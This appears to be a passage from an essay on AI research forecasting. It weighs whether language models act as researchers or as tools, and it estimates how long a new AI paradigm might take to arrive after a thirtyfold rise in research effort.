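Byrnes expects language models to be one more research tool in the search for the next paradigm. On this view, a company may run 20 million copies without having 20 million researchers. If the copies make each human researcher 50% more productive at searching, h rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, even if every human researcher's work counts in full. A forecaster who believed that research effort had risen thirtyfold would calculate a θ of 0.12 from that rise.

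Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to follow soon after AI research accelerates, and Greenblatt's AutomatedCorp would find them far sooner than any human company. But Greenblatt assumes that AutomatedCorp's staff all match the best human researchers and are varied enough to find the best ideas. Byrnes could accept a high θ for such researchers and still deny that a language model will ever be one. The disagreement is therefore more about which systems count as researchers than about what large numbers of researchers could do.

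The mathematical results count against the strongest version of Byrnes's view, since a mere tool would not solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The tests of AI research fit his view much better. Language models in 2026 seem to be excellent researchers when they can check their ideas easily, and mediocre otherwise.

For a thirtyfold jump, a θ of 1 would require thirty times as many different ideas and enough compute to test them, and neither condition seems to hold for present language models. A θ of exactly 0 is also unlikely, because even a company with no spare compute could use extra researchers to choose its experiments better. The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, and the waits assume an arrival rate of 0.1 per year before the jump.

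| Kind of system | Plausible θ | Median wait after a thirtyfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Language models like those of 2026, with fixed compute | 0.1 to 0.4 | 4.9 to 1.8 years |
| Varied AI researchers as good as the best people, with new ideas that show their value in small experiments | 0.4 to 0.7 | 1.8 years to 8 months |

If a new paradigm shows its value only in very large experiments, the first row might apply even to excellent AI researchers until companies have more chips.

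More capable systems could also shorten the wait by raising each researcher's chance of success. At a θ of 0.2, running thirty times as many copies of a model about doubles the arrival rate. A model twice as likely to pick the right experiment would have the same effect with no extra copies.
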